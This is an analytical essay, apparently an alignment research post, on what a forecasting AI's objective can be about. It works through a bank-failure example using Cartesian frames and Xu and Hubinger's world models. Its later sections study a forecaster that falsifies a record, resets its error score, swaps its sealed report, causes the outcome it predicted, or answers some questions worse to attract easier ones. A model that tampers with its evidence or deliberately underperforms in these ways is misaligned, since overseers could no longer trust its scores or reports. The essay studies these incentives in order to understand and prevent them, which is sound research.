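What an agent can observe can also depend on how much detail the worlds contain, as with the agent that looked out of the window. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, gives an example closer to a predictor, in which an AI receives a number and answers whether it is prime. The AI can answer without thinking, or use energy to compute the answer and become hot. It can observe whether the number is prime if the worlds leave out heat, but not if they include it, because it has no strategy that is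 always accurate and always cool.

The same thing happens in the sealed bank frame if we stop recording the report. All three rows become $S, F, S, F$ and collapse into one, so the forecaster, like any agent with a single option, would count as observing whether the bank fails. This is plainly an artefact of the description. Dropping the report doesn't change whether failure is environment-determined, though. One hope in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* was to separate features of agency that depend strongly on how we divide up the world from those that don't. By that standard, "the report doesn't affect the outcome" is a more robust claim about a predictor than "the predictor can't see the outcome".

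### An accuracy objective needs both the report and the outcome

If all we need to know is whether the report affects the bank, we can drop the report from the worlds and keep only survival or failure. The published frame then collapses:

$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reass.} & \text{panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.20 & S & S & S & F \\ 0.30 & S & S & S & F \\ 0.95 & S & F & F & F \end{array} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reass. or panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.20 \text{ or } 0.30 & S & S & F \\ 0.95 & S & F & F \end{array}$$

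The reports 0.20 and 0.30 are now one option, because they have the same effect on every kind of bank. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to save banks. But a utility function on these worlds assigns one number to survival and one to failure, so it must value the two reports equally in every environment and cannot express a preference for accuracy. If the bank survives, the log loss is 0.223 for a report of 0.20 and 0.357 for a report of 0.30, so an accuracy objective must distinguish the two reports. Recording only the report would be no better, because scoring a report also requires the outcome.

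With both in the worlds, log loss is an ordinary function on worlds, and we can apply it to each cell of the published frame:

$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reassurable} & \text{panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.20 & 0.223 & 0.223 & 0.223 & 1.609 \\ 0.30 & 0.357 & 0.357 & 0.357 & 1.204 \\ 0.95 & 2.996 & 0.051 & 0.051 & 0.051 \end{array}$$

The objective depends only on these numbers, but the modeller needs more detail to check whether the report affects the bank. Suppose we add a report of 0.05. A forecaster that reports 0.05 when the bank survives has a loss of 0.051, the same as one that reports 0.95 when the bank fails. Worlds that recorded only the loss would treat these two results as identical. "The bank fails" would then no longer be an event, so we could not ask whether the report affects it.

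Some objectives need worlds with still more detail. On one defensible reading of "predict accurately", the forecaster should report the chance of failure as it stood before anyone read the report. To score a published report this way, we have to compare it with what the bank would have done had the report stayed sealed. A reassurable bank would have failed and a panicky one would have survived. But the columns for these two banks are identical in the published frame, even when each world records both the report and the outcome. A utility function on those worlds can't distinguish the two banks, so it can't express this objective. We would have to add the kind of bank to each world, or at least a record of what would have happened had the report stayed sealed.

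Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is a published design similar to the sealed report. It is a question-answering AI that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. The original version used a utility function for training. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that this isn't necessary, and that a simple sequence predictor can also be counterfactual. In the terms used here, scoring happens in the sealed frame, where the outcome is environment-determined, even though people may later publish and act on the reports.

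### What the modeller has to supply

Once we add what a frame lacks, a probability $P(e)$ for each environment and a utility $U(w)$ for each world, each option has an expected utility,

$$V(a) = \sum_{e \in E} P(e)\, U(a \cdot e).$$

If $U$ is minus the log loss and the report is sealed, the calculation is the same as for rain, and 0.30 ranks highest. If we merge duplicate columns first, we have to add their probabilities, so the three columns of the collapsed published frame get 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. Ranking the options this way doesn't establish that the forecaster chooses the highest-ranked one, which needs separate evidence about the system.

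The modeller still has several choices to make. As we saw, adding a row for silence can change whether the outcome is environment-determined, and the detail in the worlds limits which objectives we can state. The result also depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment, even when the physical events are the same. Suppose an editor decides whether to print the report, and this month locks it in a drawer. If we treat the forecaster alone as the agent and assume that the editor keeps the drawer locked, failure is environment-determined. If we treat the forecaster and the editor together as the agent, it isn't, because they could have published the report.

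*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a more general version of this point, arguing that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of arbitrary commitments that includes where the boundary lies. It cites Jiang's 2019 result that even a reinforcement learning agent's optimal policy, the behaviour that would earn it the most reward, can change with the boundary. Claims about a predictor's influence can still be meaningful, but two people must agree on the boundary before they can test such a claim together.

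There seems to be no published work that uses Cartesian frames to ask whether a prediction affects its outcome. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* comes closest, applying an extended version of frames to language models. It treats a language model as a simulator, a system that internally represents possible configurations of the real world. The agents are the characters and processes it simulates. Their joint choices determine a world, and a separate function turns the history of the simulation into a probability distribution over the next token. That distribution is the report, but it is not an option of any agent in the framework. The paper also drops the distinction between agent and environment as unimportant for its purposes, and holds that a simulator is not a single persistent agent and does not optimise for low predictive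 loss. To ask whether the report affects its outcome, one would have to redraw the boundary around the language model itself and treat its possible reports as options.

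## What can a predictor's objective be about in a Cartesian world model?

A Cartesian frame maps an option and an environment directly to a finished world. It can include the forecaster's memory, or the source from which the forecaster learns whether the bank failed, only as details of its worlds. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes them separate parts of the model and adds time. We can then write down objectives about the bank, the evidence the forecaster receives and the forecaster's memory, and see where these objectives differ.

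### The parts of the model

The model has four sets: environment states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$ and actions $A$. (In a Cartesian frame, an environment was a complete rule for responding to the agent's choice. Here an environment state describes a single moment and changes over time.) Four maps connect the sets:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{observe} &: E \to \Delta O \\
\text{orient} &: O \times I \to \Delta I \\
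\text{decide} &: I \to A \\
\text{execute} &: E \times A \to \Delta E
\end{aligned}$$

$\Delta O$ is the set of probability distributions over $O$, so *observe* gives a probability for each observation in a given environment state. If the agent sees through a video camera, *observe* describes what the camera would show. *Orient* describes how the agent's internal state changes when an observation arrives, for instance how raw images become memories. *Decide* picks an action from the internal state alone. *Execute* describes what the action does to the environment, like the code that turns button presses into moves in a game.

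A Cartesian world model is the seven-part tuple

$$(E, O, I, A, \text{observe}, \text{orient}, \text{execute}).$$

Decide isn't in the tuple, because the tuple describes the situation in which the agent has to choose. One step of the model starts from an environment state $e$ and an internal state $i$ and runs as follows:

$$a = \text{decide}(i), \qquad e' \sim \text{execute}(e, a), \qquad o \sim \text{observe}(e'), \qquad i' \sim \text{orient}(o, i).$$

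In the bank example, let one step be a month. The environment state includes the kind of bank, whether it has failed, the envelope or newspaper containing the report, and a regulator's record of failed banks. The forecaster's observation is the bank's entry in that record at the end of the month. Suppose the bank is reassurable, the report will be sealed, and the forecaster reports the probability held in its memory, 0.30. Execute leads to a state in which the bank has failed and the envelope contains 0.30. Observe yields the entry "failed", unless the regulator has made a mistake. Orient then adds this entry to the forecaster's memory, along with an error score of 1.204, the log loss of the report.

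Xu and Hubinger collect what happened in a step into a context, $c_t = (e_t, i_t, a_t, o_t)$. The states $e_t$ and $i_t$ precede the action, while the observation $o_t$ comes from the environment after the action. In the example, $c_0$ therefore combines a bank that is still open with an observation that it has failed. This difference in timing affects which forecasts we can score.

### A decision process without a reward

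Cartesian world models adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices. At each step the process is in some state and the agent takes an action. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" means here. A reward function assigns numbers to states, or to states and actions, and the best behaviour has the highest expected total reward. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state.

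Xu and Hubinger remove the reward and the discount factor (which makes later rewards count for less) and add internal states. They take the phrase "world model" from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Inverse Reward Design* uses it for a Markov decision process without rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* separates the reward from the world model so that different rewards can be compared in the same world. In its example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention. In a world model without lava, her reward leads to the same behaviour as one that penalises lava, so the robot should treat her reward as evidence about what she wanted, not as a definition of it. We likewise need to hold the world fixed while varying the forecaster's objective.

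A utility function can replace the reward without loss. Xu and Hubinger start with a partially observable process with reward $R(e,a)$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and keep its states, actions, observations and probabilities. The internal states are all possible probability distributions over environment states, and orient is the Bayesian update of such a distribution. With the utility function $\gamma^t R(e,a)$, the same behaviour is optimal in the original process and the new model.

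The translation doesn't always work in reverse, because an ideal agent in the standard process has infinitely many possible beliefs, whereas a Cartesian world model can give its agent a small, finite memory. Xu and Hubinger call this difference basically a technicality and suggest that a looser definition of equivalence might remove it. But the explicit memory is useful for describing a predictor. A real forecaster might have room to store its last report and an error score but not a probability distribution over everything, and we may want to ask whether its objective is about that memory.

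A Markov decision process usually describes a situation that an agent faces, whereas Xu and Hubinger intend their model to describe how an agent might represent itself and its situation while maximising an explicit utility function.

### Four types of objective

A utility function can depend on any of the four sets. Let $T$ be the collection of sets it depends on, and let $c_t|_T$ be the context with everything else removed. The agent maximises

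$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U_T(c_t|_T,\, t)\right].$$

Xu and Hubinger call such objectives consequential. They also consider structural objectives, which concern the maps, and conditional objectives, which take something as given before assigning utilities. Consequential objectives have four pure types, each depending on a single set.

An environment-based objective assigns utility to environment states. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe. Xu and Hubinger imagine one that can act only through a computer. Its observations are the possible images on a 1080 by 1920 monitor, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. Its utility function takes neither as input, so paperclips count even if they never appear on the screen.

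An observation-based objective assigns utility to observations. One example is a bot that aims to build itself a perfect virtual reality. An internal-based objective assigns utility to internal states, as with a meditation bot that values only inner peace.

Finally, an action-based objective assigns utility to actions. Twitch-bot, for example, has two actions, twitching and not twitching, and it values twitching, so it twitches whatever the consequences. It has no sensors or memory, so $O$ and $I$ each have a single empty element.

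Many objectives combine types. A utilitarian who refuses to lie even for a good cause has preferences about both environment states and actions. According to Xu and Hubinger, a question-answering system has preferences about internal states and actions together, because the right answer depends on the question in its memory.

*Locality of goals*, an earlier post, credits the fourfold division to a conversation with Hubinger and adds the example of a series of twitching robots. The first just twitches. The second aims to twitch as much as possible over the next second, the third over the next two seconds, and so on up to one that aims to do so over the whole future. All of them value the same action, but the last has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

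The second argument of $U_T$ in Xu and Hubinger's formula is time. They call an agent time-limited myopic if its utility is zero at every step after $t = 0$, and the agent is far-sighted if its utility hardly changes with $t$. Twitch-bot is myopic because its utility is 1 for twitching at $t = 0$ and zero otherwise. Xu and Hubinger conclude that it always twitches, which makes sense only if $t$ restarts at each decision, so that $t = 0$ means "now".

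The weighting matters for a forecaster too. Suppose it has to make twelve sealed monthly forecasts, each of an event with a true chance of failure of 0.30. An honest report has an expected loss of about 0.611. If some action this month would make the other eleven outcomes certain, a forecaster that weights all twelve losses equally would accept up to $11 \times 0.611 \approx 6.7$ of extra loss now to take it, while one that counts only the present forecast would accept none.

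### Accuracy relates a report to an outcome

None of the four pure types can express a preference for accuracy, at least while the report is an action and appears nowhere else in the model. Accuracy, measured by the log loss $\ell(p, y)$, depends on both the report $p$ and the outcome $y$. As we saw with frames, a utility function that depends on only one of them can't express a preference for accuracy, and each pure type omits at least one. An observation-based objective, for instance, expresses only a preference about entries in the record.

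Since the agent adds up utilities over time, we might try giving it one amount for the report and a separate amount for the outcome. This can't work either. If the loss had the form $f(p) + g(y)$, swapping the outcomes between two reports would leave the total unchanged. But

$$\ell(0.20, \text{survives}) + \ell(0.30, \text{fails}) = 0.223 + 1.204 = 1.427,$$

$$\ell(0.20, \text{fails}) + \ell(0.30, \text{survives}) = 1.609 + 0.357 = 1.966.$$

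When the report is sealed, it has no effect on $g(y)$, so a forecaster with a separable objective would pick whichever report had the best $f(p)$. It would give the same number every month, whatever it had learned about the bank. An accuracy objective has to evaluate the report and the outcome jointly, in one function.

### A forecast has to last until its outcome

The time indexing causes a problem here because the utility function receives one context at a time. The report $a_0$ is in $c_0$, but the state of the bank at the end of the month, $e_1$, is in $c_1$, so no single context contains both.

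The same problem arises for rewards in general. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) studies tasks in which the reward depends on a history, such as rewarding a care robot for ensuring that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The usual solution is to enlarge the state until it contains enough of the history. To reward only the first achievement of a goal, for example, each state needs one extra bit recording whether the agent has already achieved it. A forecast needs more than one bit, but we likewise have to store the report until the outcome is known.

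The environment can store the report. In the bank example, execute puts the report into the envelope or the newspaper, so $e_1$ includes both the report and the bank. The forecaster's memory can also store it, though less directly, because orient receives the old internal state and the observation but not the action. When decide is a fixed function of the internal state, orient can compute the report from the old internal state. If the forecaster chose its report partly at random, it would have to observe the report to remember it.

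Storing the report in the environment changes the type of the objective. If the environment state $e$ includes both the stored report $r(e)$ and what happened to the bank, $y(e)$, then $-\ell(r(e), y(e))$ is formally a pure environment-based objective, even though it still relates a report to an outcome. So a label such as "environment-based" is uninformative until we know what the modeller has included in the environment. Storage also gives the forecaster something new to tamper with. Suppose it sealed a report of 0.20 in an envelope and the bank failed. If it can replace the sealed report with 0.95, its loss falls from 1.609 to 0.051, without any change to the bank or to the original forecast.

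There are two ways to avoid storage. The first uses the fact that $o_0$ comes after $a_0$ but belongs to the same context, so a utility function can compare a report with the next observation. This covers next-token prediction. If a language model aimed to minimise its log loss on the next token, we could write its utility as $\ln a(o)$, where the action $a$ is a probability distribution over tokens and $o$ is the token that follows. It also covers the bank, if each step lasts a month and we score the report against the record. If each step lasted a day, the entry would arrive thirty steps later and we would need storage again.

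The other way is to replace the actual loss with an expected one:

$$U_{\{E,A\}}(e, a, 0) = -\sum_{e'} \text{execute}(e' \mid e, a)\; \ell(a, y(e')).$$

This utility function uses only the starting state and the report. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks the reports exactly as it would if we stored each report and scored it a month later, provided that nobody alters the stored copy. But the utility function now contains the model's own account of how banks behave. It scores the report against the chance of failure according to execute, not against what the bank later does, so the score will be wrong if execute is wrong about depositors.

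The indexing also makes "myopic" an awkward word for a forecaster. Taken literally, a time-limited myopic agent gets utility only from $c_0$, and its action can't change $e_0$ or $i_0$, which are already settled. If its objective were purely environment-based or internal-based, it would be indifferent between its actions. Xu and Hubinger presumably don't intend this, since they describe myopic agents as seeking the largest immediate increase in utility. For a forecaster, the natural fix is to count the present forecast's score whenever it arrives and give no weight to later forecasts.

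### The bank, the record and the memory

With one-month steps, we can now write three objectives that someone might describe as "predict accurately". All three ignore later forecasts:

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{bank}}(e_1) &= -\ell\big(r(e_1),\, y(e_1)\big) \\
U_{\text{record}}(a_0, o_0) &= -\ell\big(a_0,\, \hat{y}(o_0)\big) \\
U_{\text{memory}}(i_1) &= -s(i_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The bank objective compares the stored report with what really happened. The record objective compares the report with $\hat{y}(o_0)$, the outcome according to the regulator's entry, so it depends on an action and an observation. The memory objective depends only on $s(i_1)$, the error score in the forecaster's memory, so it is a pure internal-based objective. It concerns accuracy only while the score stays tied to the forecast and the bank.

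If the record is always correct and orient always computes the score properly, the three numbers are equal. They can differ when the forecaster can interfere. Suppose the forecaster has sealed a report of 0.20 on a bank that is about to fail, and that it can take one more action before the month ends.

| Further action | Loss against the bank | Loss against the record | Error score in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
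| None | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Rescue the bank | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Falsify the record to show survival | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Reset the error score to zero | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 |

Information flows from the bank to the record and from the record to the memory, so interference at any point changes only the numbers downstream of it. A forecaster with the memory objective gains from rescuing the bank, falsifying the record or resetting its score, and gains most from the reset. One with the record objective gains from the first two but not the third. One with the bank objective gains only from changing the bank (or from swapping the stored report).

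*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a compact notation for the difference between what happens to the bank and what the record says. A principal, such as a judge at a chess game, looks at the true state and issues a reward $\check{r}$. The agent receives only $d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ is a "self-delusion function" that depends on the state. If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the judge decided. In the forecaster's case, the function returns the true outcome if the record is accurate and always returns "survives" if the record has been falsified.

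In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau argue formally, though without a full proof, that a system rewarded for predicting its inputs would exploit this gap. They describe a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Their prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. They argue that once the agent is confident that the box exists, it will set the box to produce a predictable sequence, blocking out the harder-to-predict world. The argument depends on a feature of their agent that the bank forecaster lacks. The agent's predictions come from a fixed formula, so its actions can raise its score only by changing what it observes or how soon it learns the pattern. A forecaster whose only action is its report could still improve by reporting better.

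It might seem that the bank objective is unattainable, because the forecaster never has direct contact with the bank. A comment on *Locality of goals* makes this objection in general form. A system can check only its inputs, outputs and internal states, so a goal about the environment is just shorthand for a goal about those three. The premise is right, but it concerns how the system finds out whether it has succeeded. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows how the objective could still be about something unobserved. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from the history $h$ of its actions and observations, then calculates

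$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this to believing that his dogs are content in the kitchen while he can neither see nor hear them. What matters to him is the dogs, and so he has a reason to avoid being deceived about them.

Suppose the forecaster has sealed a report of 0.20 but believes the chance of failure is 0.30. Its expected loss against the bank is then 0.639. If it knowingly falsifies the record to read "survives", it learns nothing about the bank from that entry, so its expected loss against the bank stays at 0.639, but its loss against the record drops to 0.223. The two objectives therefore favor different actions, even though the forecaster will see the same entry either way.

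This depends on the forecaster knowing that the record is false. If someone else falsifies it without the forecaster noticing, the forecaster's beliefs will follow the record. Hibbard also supports his method with two simple examples, not a general proof. The designer has to describe what matters, here a bank's failure, before the agent has learned its model, and the learned model may contain nothing that matches the description. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the agent's model of the environment become errors in its utility function.

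Even if all this worked, the bank objective would give the forecaster a reason to change the bank, and if the newspaper publishes the report, the forecaster needs no special powers to do so. It might rescue the bank, but a forecaster that had reported 0.95 would gain by making the bank fail. There are also harmless ways to gain. Xu and Hubinger point out that agents can improve by getting better sensors or more memory. Similarly, a forecaster that found out which kind of bank it faced could seal a report near 0 or 1 and lower its loss under all three objectives. The formula for the bank objective doesn't distinguish this from sabotage, because both make the report agree with the outcome.

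In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want a predictor that lacks such incentives. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They plan to train it without feedback from the effects of its deployed outputs, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about those effects. A forecaster with any of the three objectives above is not disinterested when it can affect what it is scored on. A disinterested forecaster might still publish a report that starts a bank run, since it can't stop people from reading the report, but it wouldn't have chosen the report for that purpose.

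### Two kinds of wireheading

Falsifying the record and resetting the error score would both usually count as wireheading. The word comes from Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments, in which, as Hibbard recounts, rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In AI research, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies it to agents that subvert their evidence or their reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* extends it to agents that have no reward signal but use a delusion box, and notes that people also use it for another way an agent's utility function can become corrupted.

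Xu and Hubinger argue that the word "wireheading" conflates two types of objective. An internal-based agent wireheads by changing its internal state, for example by putting wires in its brain, while an observation-based agent does so by changing its observations, for example by building a virtual reality. The internal-based agent may also change its observations, since they affect its internal state, but the observation-based agent typically has no reason to touch its brain. The table shows the same asymmetry, since falsifying the record helps both the record objective and the memory objective, but resetting the score helps only the memory objective.

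The two cases look more alike in the seven-part model than the examples suggest. An action can affect the internal state only by changing the environment, which then changes the internal state through an observation. To represent the forecaster resetting its error score, we have to say that it triggers some signal, such as a maintenance command, which arrives as an observation and which orient turns into a score of zero. We also have to represent a wire in the brain as acting through an observation.

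Xu and Hubinger also ask whether an action-based agent such as twitch-bot is wireheading. Neither answer seems right to them, which they take as a sign that the concept is confused. They add that, to an observation-based agent, environment-based agents are the ones behaving strangely, because they ignore virtual reality. Ring and Orseau similarly observe that an agent that takes this kind of shortcut is just doing its job from its own perspective.

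"Wireheading" seems to describe a mismatch between an agent's objective and what somebody wanted from it. An insurer whose contracts pay out according to the regulator's record might want forecasts of the record, mistakes included. An objective about the record would be appropriate for that insurer, though falsifying the record would still be fraud. Objectives that depend on observations also don't always lead to tampering. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and they argue that its ideal version wouldn't consistently use the delusion box, because it would learn nothing about the world outside the box from observations it had written itself.

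So the claim that a forecaster "won't wirehead" isn't precise enough to check. One observer might look for a falsified record, and another for a reset error score. Both might pass a forecaster that publishes 0.95 to make the bank fail, since its score and record would be accurate and its memory intact.

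## Can the objective concern how the predictor answers, not what follows?

All three accuracy objectives in the previous section gave the forecaster a reason to interfere with whatever determined its score. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also considers objectives about how the forecaster answers, in the hope that it would then gain nothing by changing the world.

### Utility over the decision function

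Adding decide, the map from internal states to actions, to a Cartesian world model gives an eight-part model that describes the agent along with its situation. Let $C + d$ be the world model $C$ completed with the decision function $d$. A structural objective assigns a utility to each $C + d$, and the agent implements

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in A^I} U(C + d),$$

where $A^I$ is the set of all functions from internal states to actions. In internal state $i$, the agent then takes the action $d^*(i)$. One could also define utilities over observe, orient or execute, but the agent chooses only its own decision function, so in this model it could never change them.

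To give the forecaster such an objective, we need a target function $\tau : I \to A$. For each internal state, which includes the question and whatever the forecaster knows, $\tau$ gives the report that the forecaster ought to make. We also need a distance between reports. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a target $t$ and a report $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, p) = t \ln\frac{t}{p} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}.$$

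This is the extra expected log loss from reporting $p$ when the true probability is $t$. If the target is 0.30, a report of 0.20 has a divergence of $0.639 - 0.611 = 0.028$, and only a report of 0.30 has a divergence of zero. The structural objective is then

$$U(C + d) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tau(i) \,\|\, d(i))\big],$$

where the distribution $P$ determines how much each internal state counts. Xu and Hubinger give a similar formula for a bot that answers questions typed at a terminal. Its target is HCH, an idealised human who can consult copies of the same idealised human. (Their formula lacks the minus sign, which would reward the bot for being far from the target. This is presumably a slip.) They also point out a flaw in the measure. If the target rules something out completely and the agent gives it a probability of 0.01, the divergence is only about 0.010. That hardly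 matters in a forecast, but it could matter a lot in a system that acts on random samples from its own output.

This utility compares $d$ with a fixed target, so rescuing the bank, falsifying the record or resetting the error score doesn't change it. Not all structural utilities have this protection. Xu and Hubinger show how to turn a utility over environment states into a structural one, by running $C + d$ forward and adding up the utilities of the resulting states. A forecaster with that kind of objective would have all its old reasons to interfere.

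Somebody has to specify the target $\tau$, which requires making the same hard choice. For a report that will appear in the newspaper, $\tau$ might give 0.20, 0.30 or 0.95. Once that value is fixed, two observers can agree on whether the forecaster's answers match it, which they couldn't do if the objective were "predict accurately".

If nobody can write $\tau$ down, an overseer could approve or disapprove of whole decision functions. Xu and Hubinger expect an overtly manipulative function to get low approval, but one that only looks safe might get high approval. Their earlier post *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that an overseer can't judge an answer without learning something about it, and whatever the overseer learns can also persuade them.

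### An equivalent objective over states and reports

Xu and Hubinger prove that a purely structural agent of this kind behaves exactly like a myopic agent whose utility depends on its internal state and action. Suppose $d^*$ is the structural agent's best decision function. Define

$$u(i, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = d^*(i), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

for the present step, with zero utility at every later step. The myopic agent can't change its present state $i$, so it maximises $u$ by choosing $d^*(i)$, as the structural agent does.

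Conversely, suppose a myopic utility $u(i,a)$ has a single best action $d^*(i)$ in each state $i$. If $C + d$ has utility 1 when $d = d^*$ and 0 otherwise, the structural agent implements $d^*$ and again makes the same choices as the myopic agent.

The proof assumes no ties, which Xu and Hubinger set aside as having measure zero. But some natural objectives consist almost entirely of ties. One example is requiring the forecaster to give the same number whether its report will be sealed or published. As a structural objective, this gives utility 1 to every $d$ with $d(\text{sealed}) = d(\text{published})$. No function $u(i,a)$ can express this, because it would have to rate all reports equally in each state, and then sealing 0.20 and publishing 0.95 would also satisfy the objective. The equivalence therefore holds for a particular agent that has settled on one best function, but structural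 objectives can state requirements that objectives over state-action pairs can't.

According to Xu and Hubinger, the two agents behave identically but have different types of utility function and reach their decisions in different ways. The structural agent compares whole decision functions, whereas the myopic agent compares actions in its current state. With three possible reports and four internal states, the structural agent compares $3^4 = 81$ functions and the myopic agent compares three reports.

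The difference between the structural and myopic agents is hard to rely on when the objective is the average divergence from a target and $P$ is fixed. The average has a separate term for each state, so the easiest way to find the best function is to find the best report for each state, as the myopic agent does. Someone inspecting an efficient structural agent might therefore find no search over functions.

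The difference matters more when the terms interact, as they do in the consistency example. They also interact when a network has to use one limited set of parameters for every question, so that improving some answers worsens others. This is the case when training a language model. The model's average log loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the distribution of the training text, so training searches for a decision function close to a target. But as with the training loss, attributing this objective to the trained network would require separate evidence, in this case that the network itself compares decision functions.

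### Attracting easy questions

Defining $P$ as the distribution of questions that people actually ask causes a problem, because people choose their questions partly by how well the system answers. Xu and Hubinger call this the input distribution problem and give the example that what people google depends on what Google can do.

Suppose customers ask the forecaster about large and small banks. Its reports match the target exactly for large banks. For small banks, the target is 0.10 in half the cases and 0.50 in the other half, and the forecaster isn't powerful enough to work out which. Its rough analysis is right three times out of four. When the analysis points to 0.10, its best report is $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.20$, and when it points to 0.50, its best report is 0.40. The forecaster could instead ignore the analysis and report 0.30 for every small bank. Customers would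 soon notice that these reports don't help them tell small banks apart, and would mostly stop asking for them.

| Report for small banks | Average divergence on small banks | Share of questions about small banks | Average divergence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (0.20 or 0.40) | 0.078 | 50% | 0.039 |
| Always 0.30 | 0.102 | 10% | 0.010 |

The forecaster gets worse at small banks and no better at large ones, yet its overall score improves. If half the questions had still been about small banks, always reporting 0.30 would have raised the average to 0.051. A forecaster that matched the target everywhere could not lower its average, which is zero whatever people ask. So the problem affects only predictors that do worse on some questions than others, which presumably includes every real one.

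Whether reporting 0.30 benefits the forecaster also depends on how strongly the questions respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, writes the data distribution as a function of the deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also includes changes that the model doesn't cause. If we likewise let a share $\alpha$ of the questions respond to the forecaster as in the table, while the rest always split evenly, reporting 0.30 benefits the forecaster only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.30.

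People adapt their questions to AI systems. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without telling them which model they had. Those with the stronger DALL-E 3 did better than those with DALL-E 2, and 49% of the gain came from the different prompts they wrote. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 2025. The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was a shift from spelling out the action users wanted to leaving the system to infer it.

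Users also choose what to ask. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic estimated that its model succeeded half the time on Claude.ai tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, compared with 2 hours for a fixed set of test tasks. One reason it gives is that users bring tasks they expect to work. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks. These findings are good evidence that the distribution of questions changes, but they don't show a system giving worse answers in order to change it.

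Xu and Hubinger describe the link between the decision function and the questions as acausal. The forecaster's report can't change which question it has already received, but people chose that question knowing roughly what kind of forecaster they would be asking. A forecaster that treats its choice of function as applying every time the function runs might count easier questions as a benefit of that choice. There is also a causal link when this month's answers affect next month's questions. An objective that covers only the present forecast removes the causal incentive but not necessarily the acausal one.

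### Removing the distribution

One way out is to score the forecaster by its largest divergence on any question, which requires no distribution:

$$U(C + d) = -\max_{i}\, \mathrm{KL}(\tau(i) \,\|\, d(i)).$$

The forecaster can't improve this score by attracting easy questions, but in the example it would still report nearly the same number for every small bank. Its best estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Reporting 0.40 when the target is 0.10 gives a divergence of 0.226, while always reporting 0.30 never gives more than 0.116. A worst-case score therefore penalises a forecaster for using evidence that is usually right. If the forecaster is bound to do terribly on one question, its answers to the others no longer affect its score.

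The designer could instead fix $P$ in advance, for example as an even split between large and small banks. The forecaster then has no reason to discourage questions about small banks, since those questions keep half the weight even if nobody asks them. But it will put little effort into anything the designer gave little weight, and people may start to ask about those things. Xu and Hubinger consider using the questions that a human would probably ask, but note that what a human asks depends on the agent, which brings the problem back.

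A third possibility is to stop averaging and score only the answer to the present question, taking that question as given. If the bank is small, the forecaster then compares 0.078 with 0.102 and reports its best estimate.

### Conditional objectives

Xu and Hubinger develop this last idea with conditional objectives. An ordinary objective assigns a utility to its input, whereas a conditional objective takes something as given and returns a utility function. One of their examples is imprinting-bot, which imitates the first thing it sees, like a duckling. Its first observation determines what it aims at. For the forecaster, we can write

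$$i \;\mapsto\; \big(a \mapsto -\mathrm{KL}(\tau(i) \,\|\, a)\big).$$

Given its memory and the question, the forecaster aims for the report that $\tau$ assigns to them.

They propose that such an agent treat whatever it conditions on as certain. This resembles the classical Bayesian assumption, which philosophers dispute, that we learn by becoming certain of our observations. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Richard Jeffrey rejected the idea that only newly learned certainties can justify a change of belief. How much of a problem this is for the forecaster depends on what it has to be certain of.

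If the forecaster conditions on the kind of bank, Xu and Hubinger's rule is to act on the most probable kind without averaging over the others. That kind is panicky, with probability 0.65, and a panicky bank survives if the report is sealed. A forecaster certain that the bank was panicky would therefore seal a report of 0, where the right report is 0.30, and its log loss would be infinite three times in ten. Conditioning on the internal state does much less harm, because memory can hold the probabilities of all four kinds. The forecaster then needs to be certain only of what it remembers. It also doesn't have to infer which bank or observation produced that memory, which Xu and Hubinger think would bring back the input distribution problem.

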